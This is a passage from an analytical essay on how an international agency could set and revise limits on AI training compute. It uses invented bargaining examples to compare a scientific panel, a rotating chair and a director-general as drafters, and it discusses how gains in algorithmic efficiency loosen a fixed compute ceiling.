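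But a panel would make a poor drafter. It would know a lot about AI and very little about what the American or Chinese government would accept, which puts it in the first row of the earlier table. It also couldn't use its expertise to settle how much medical research or economic growth a government should give up for a lower risk. If a panel recommended a ceiling anyway, governments would probably dispute its science, as they did in the Antarctic.

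The method of appointment matters a great deal. Each member of the Antarctic committee can block its advice, but a single hostile or loyal appointee can do little on a panel of 40 that someone else selects and that decides by majority. The powers could still weaken the panel by withholding information, since American and Chinese companies own much of the evidence about the most advanced models.

#### A rotating chair

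When the chair passes from country to country in alphabetical order, no government can keep it empty by refusing every candidate, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Governments that dislike international officials may also find an ambassador easier to accept as chair, because the ambassador will soon leave the post.

The order of the rota can matter more than its fairness, because the first chair can settle the outcome. In another invented example, the status quo is 10, the United States wants 30 and China wants 50. They take turns in the chair for a year each, and each government compares a draft only with the status quo. If the United States goes first, it drafts 30, and China can't change this the next year because the United States now has what it wants and would veto any change. If China goes first, it drafts 50, and the United States can't change that for the same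 reason. If the first chair came from a third country that wanted 40, it would fix the limits at 40.

Tallberg's explanation of why governments tolerate a self-interested chair fails in this case. It relies on governments expecting their own turn, but China and the United States would both see that only the first turn was worth having. They would therefore argue about the order, and English alphabetical order would put China ahead of the United States.

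Or they might reject the first chair's draft and wait for their own turn. Suppose the United States presides first and drafts 30. If China accepts, it will be 20 points from its ideal every year. If it refuses, it will be 40 points away for one year and could then draft 50 itself. If the United States would accept 50, China does better by refusing as long as the agreement lasts more than two years. But the United States can make the same calculation when China drafts 50, and it does better by refusing if the agreement lasts more than one year. The limits could stay at 10 while each power waited for the chair.

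*One Bite at the Apple* (Kim, 2017) analyses bargaining in which a member whose proposal fails can't propose again. Under unanimity, the first proposer can end up with a smaller share than the others, who can demand more for their votes because they still have turns to propose. A member that holds a rotating chair only once in many years is in much the same position as that first proposer.

Drawing lots for the first turn would make the rota fairer, but no easier for the loser to accept. It would probably work better to give that turn to a third country whose views both powers could accept. But the powers would then have to agree on the country, and the rota would lose its main advantage.

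### How a fixed compute threshold loosens

The discussion so far has assumed that the agency's limits stay equally strict over time. But better algorithms would let developers train steadily more capable models under a fixed ceiling on training computation, like the one in MIRI's draft. Estimates of how fast this would happen vary widely.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests of AI models into one scale of capability. They then used families of models built to the same recipe to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. Their central estimate is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. The estimate depends heavily on which family they use, and the full range is from no improvement to a factor of 50.

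The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six, based on a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60. Barnett works at MIRI, and the paper examines how governments could lose the ability to carry out the kind of agreement MIRI proposes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5, ranging from roughly 1.5 to 7.5. That figure mainly concerns the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training costs.

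Once algorithms were 100 times as efficient, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2026 without exceeding MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The post calls this bad news for agreements based on computation. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the claim covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

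| Source | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 6.6 to 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Barnett, range of estimates | 3 to 60 times | 4.2 to 1.1 years |

These rates come from years when developers could keep using more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to that growth, because some methods save more in larger training runs. If so, a treaty that capped computation would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. Ho and colleagues mention the same possibility but had too little data to test it.

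#### When loosening gives the drafter power

Suppose, using an invented conversion, that each tenfold gain in efficiency weakens the agency's limits by 10 points on the AI scale. China presided first, so the limits started at 50. At a sixfold gain a year, they fall in effect to 30 after about two and a half years. The United States wanted 30 from the start, so it welcomes the decline and vetoes any repair, and the drafter can do nothing to prevent this.

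After another 15 months the limits have fallen to 20, and both powers want them tighter. The unanimity winset, the range of limits that every member prefers to the current ones, now runs from 20 to 40. An American drafter would restore the limits to 30, and a drafter who wanted strict limits could get almost 40. Drafters get the same opportunity each time the limits fall below 30.

This recurring power is weaker than it sounds. If the limits rise to 40, drift back to 20 and rise to 40 again, they average 30, the level the United States wanted. A strict drafter gains nothing by waiting until the limits fall to 10 and then proposing 50, because the average is still 30. This assumes the United States judges each proposal by its immediate effect. If it looked ahead, it might accept a stricter figure, knowing the limits would soon loosen.

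A drafter gains more when a rule stops working for everyone than when it drifts in one side's favour. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call the first case "decay". Inflation causes drift when it erodes a fixed minimum wage, and because employers gain what workers lose, the two can't agree on a repair. Traffic laws decayed when cars began killing large numbers of people in American cities. Everyone wanted new laws, and the ones that passed favoured drivers over pedestrians because drivers had more political power.

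In the model, one player proposes and the other can only accept or refuse. Each time the policy decays, the proposer offers a text that repairs it and also moves it slightly towards the proposer's ideal point. The other player accepts because a working policy that it likes slightly less is better than a broken one. Over many repairs, the policy ends up close to what the proposer wanted, even if it started in the range where gridlock would normally protect it.

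An AI agency would often have to repair its rules. Suppose the limits are at 30, and developers find a training method that the agency's definition of a training run doesn't cover. This gap is as bad for each power as moving the limits 5 points further from its ideal. China, which is drafting, proposes a new definition together with limits of just under 35. The United States accepts, because the proposal is slightly better for it than keeping the limits at 30 and leaving the gap open. After four such repairs, the limits are close to 50.

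The United States could protect itself with a rule limiting each text to one subject. It could then accept the definition and refuse the stricter limits. But the rule would also prevent the trades across issues that sometimes create a winset, such as stricter limits in return for lighter inspections.

Callander and Martin also find that slow decay is more likely to go unrepaired than a sudden failure when one side notices the decay first, because the side that knows less then turns down some deals. With a compute ceiling, the companies and their governments might notice first. Regular public measurements would reduce that advantage.

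#### Adjusting the ceiling automatically

The agency could avoid much of this by lowering the ceiling each year according to a formula. The important decision would then be which formula to use, and the estimates are little help with that. If the ceiling fell sixfold a year and efficiency improved only 2.5-fold, the limits would be nearly six times tighter in effect after two years. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, they would be 100 times looser.

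A panel could measure the improvement each year, and the formula would adjust the ceiling accordingly. This would keep the limits roughly where governments had agreed to put them, without a new vote. But the panel's findings would then change what companies could do, which would give the powers more reason to interfere with it. A cap on how far the ceiling could move in one year might make the arrangement easier to accept.

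A measure of results might also replace the ceiling on computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms for that stage wouldn't loosen such a limit, because a more efficient model would reach it sooner. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore loosen as that later stage improved.

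### Dividing the job

No candidate is good at everything, so an agency might split the work. A workable version would have three steps each year:

1. By a fixed date, a scientific panel publishes what it has learned about efficiency and danger, and proposes a range of thresholds.
2. The director-general consults both powers in private and drafts a text.
3. The rotating chair puts the text to a vote by a second fixed date.

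If someone else writes the text, it matters less that the panel doesn't know what governments would accept. The director-general can't easily misstate the evidence if the panel has already published it. The chair runs the meeting but doesn't choose the number, so the chair's government has little to gain from the post and the order of rotation no longer matters much.

Every extra participant can hold things up, so the panel should decide by majority and publish any dissent. The director-general should also be free to depart from the panel's recommended range, with an explanation. Suppose the status quo is 10, both powers would accept any figure between 10 and 50, and the panel recommends 55 to 65. A director-general who had to stay within the panel's range couldn't pass anything.

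An empty director-general's post would still be a problem. The charter could provide that the panel's lowest proposed threshold goes straight to a vote during a vacancy. Neither power could then stop a proposal by refusing to appoint anyone. Both would keep their vetoes over the limits themselves. They would therefore give up less than under negative approval with a two-objection rule, which could impose limits that one of them opposed.

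The United States might still refuse to let any international official draft the text. The most likely alternative is a pair of drafters, one from each power, who would know their own governments' limits better than an outsider would. Espinosa used pairs of ministers in a similar way in Cancún. But in an agency with two vetoes, such a pair would only move the deadlock from the vote to the drafting, because there would be no text until both drafters agreed.

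A deadline could help. If the pair missed it, the director-general's text would go to the vote instead. Each drafter would then compare the other's offers with what the director-general was likely to write. If that was 40, neither power could do better on the limits without the other doing worse. They could still improve on the text by trading limits against inspections, and two people who know their own governments' priorities are better placed to find such trades than an outside official.
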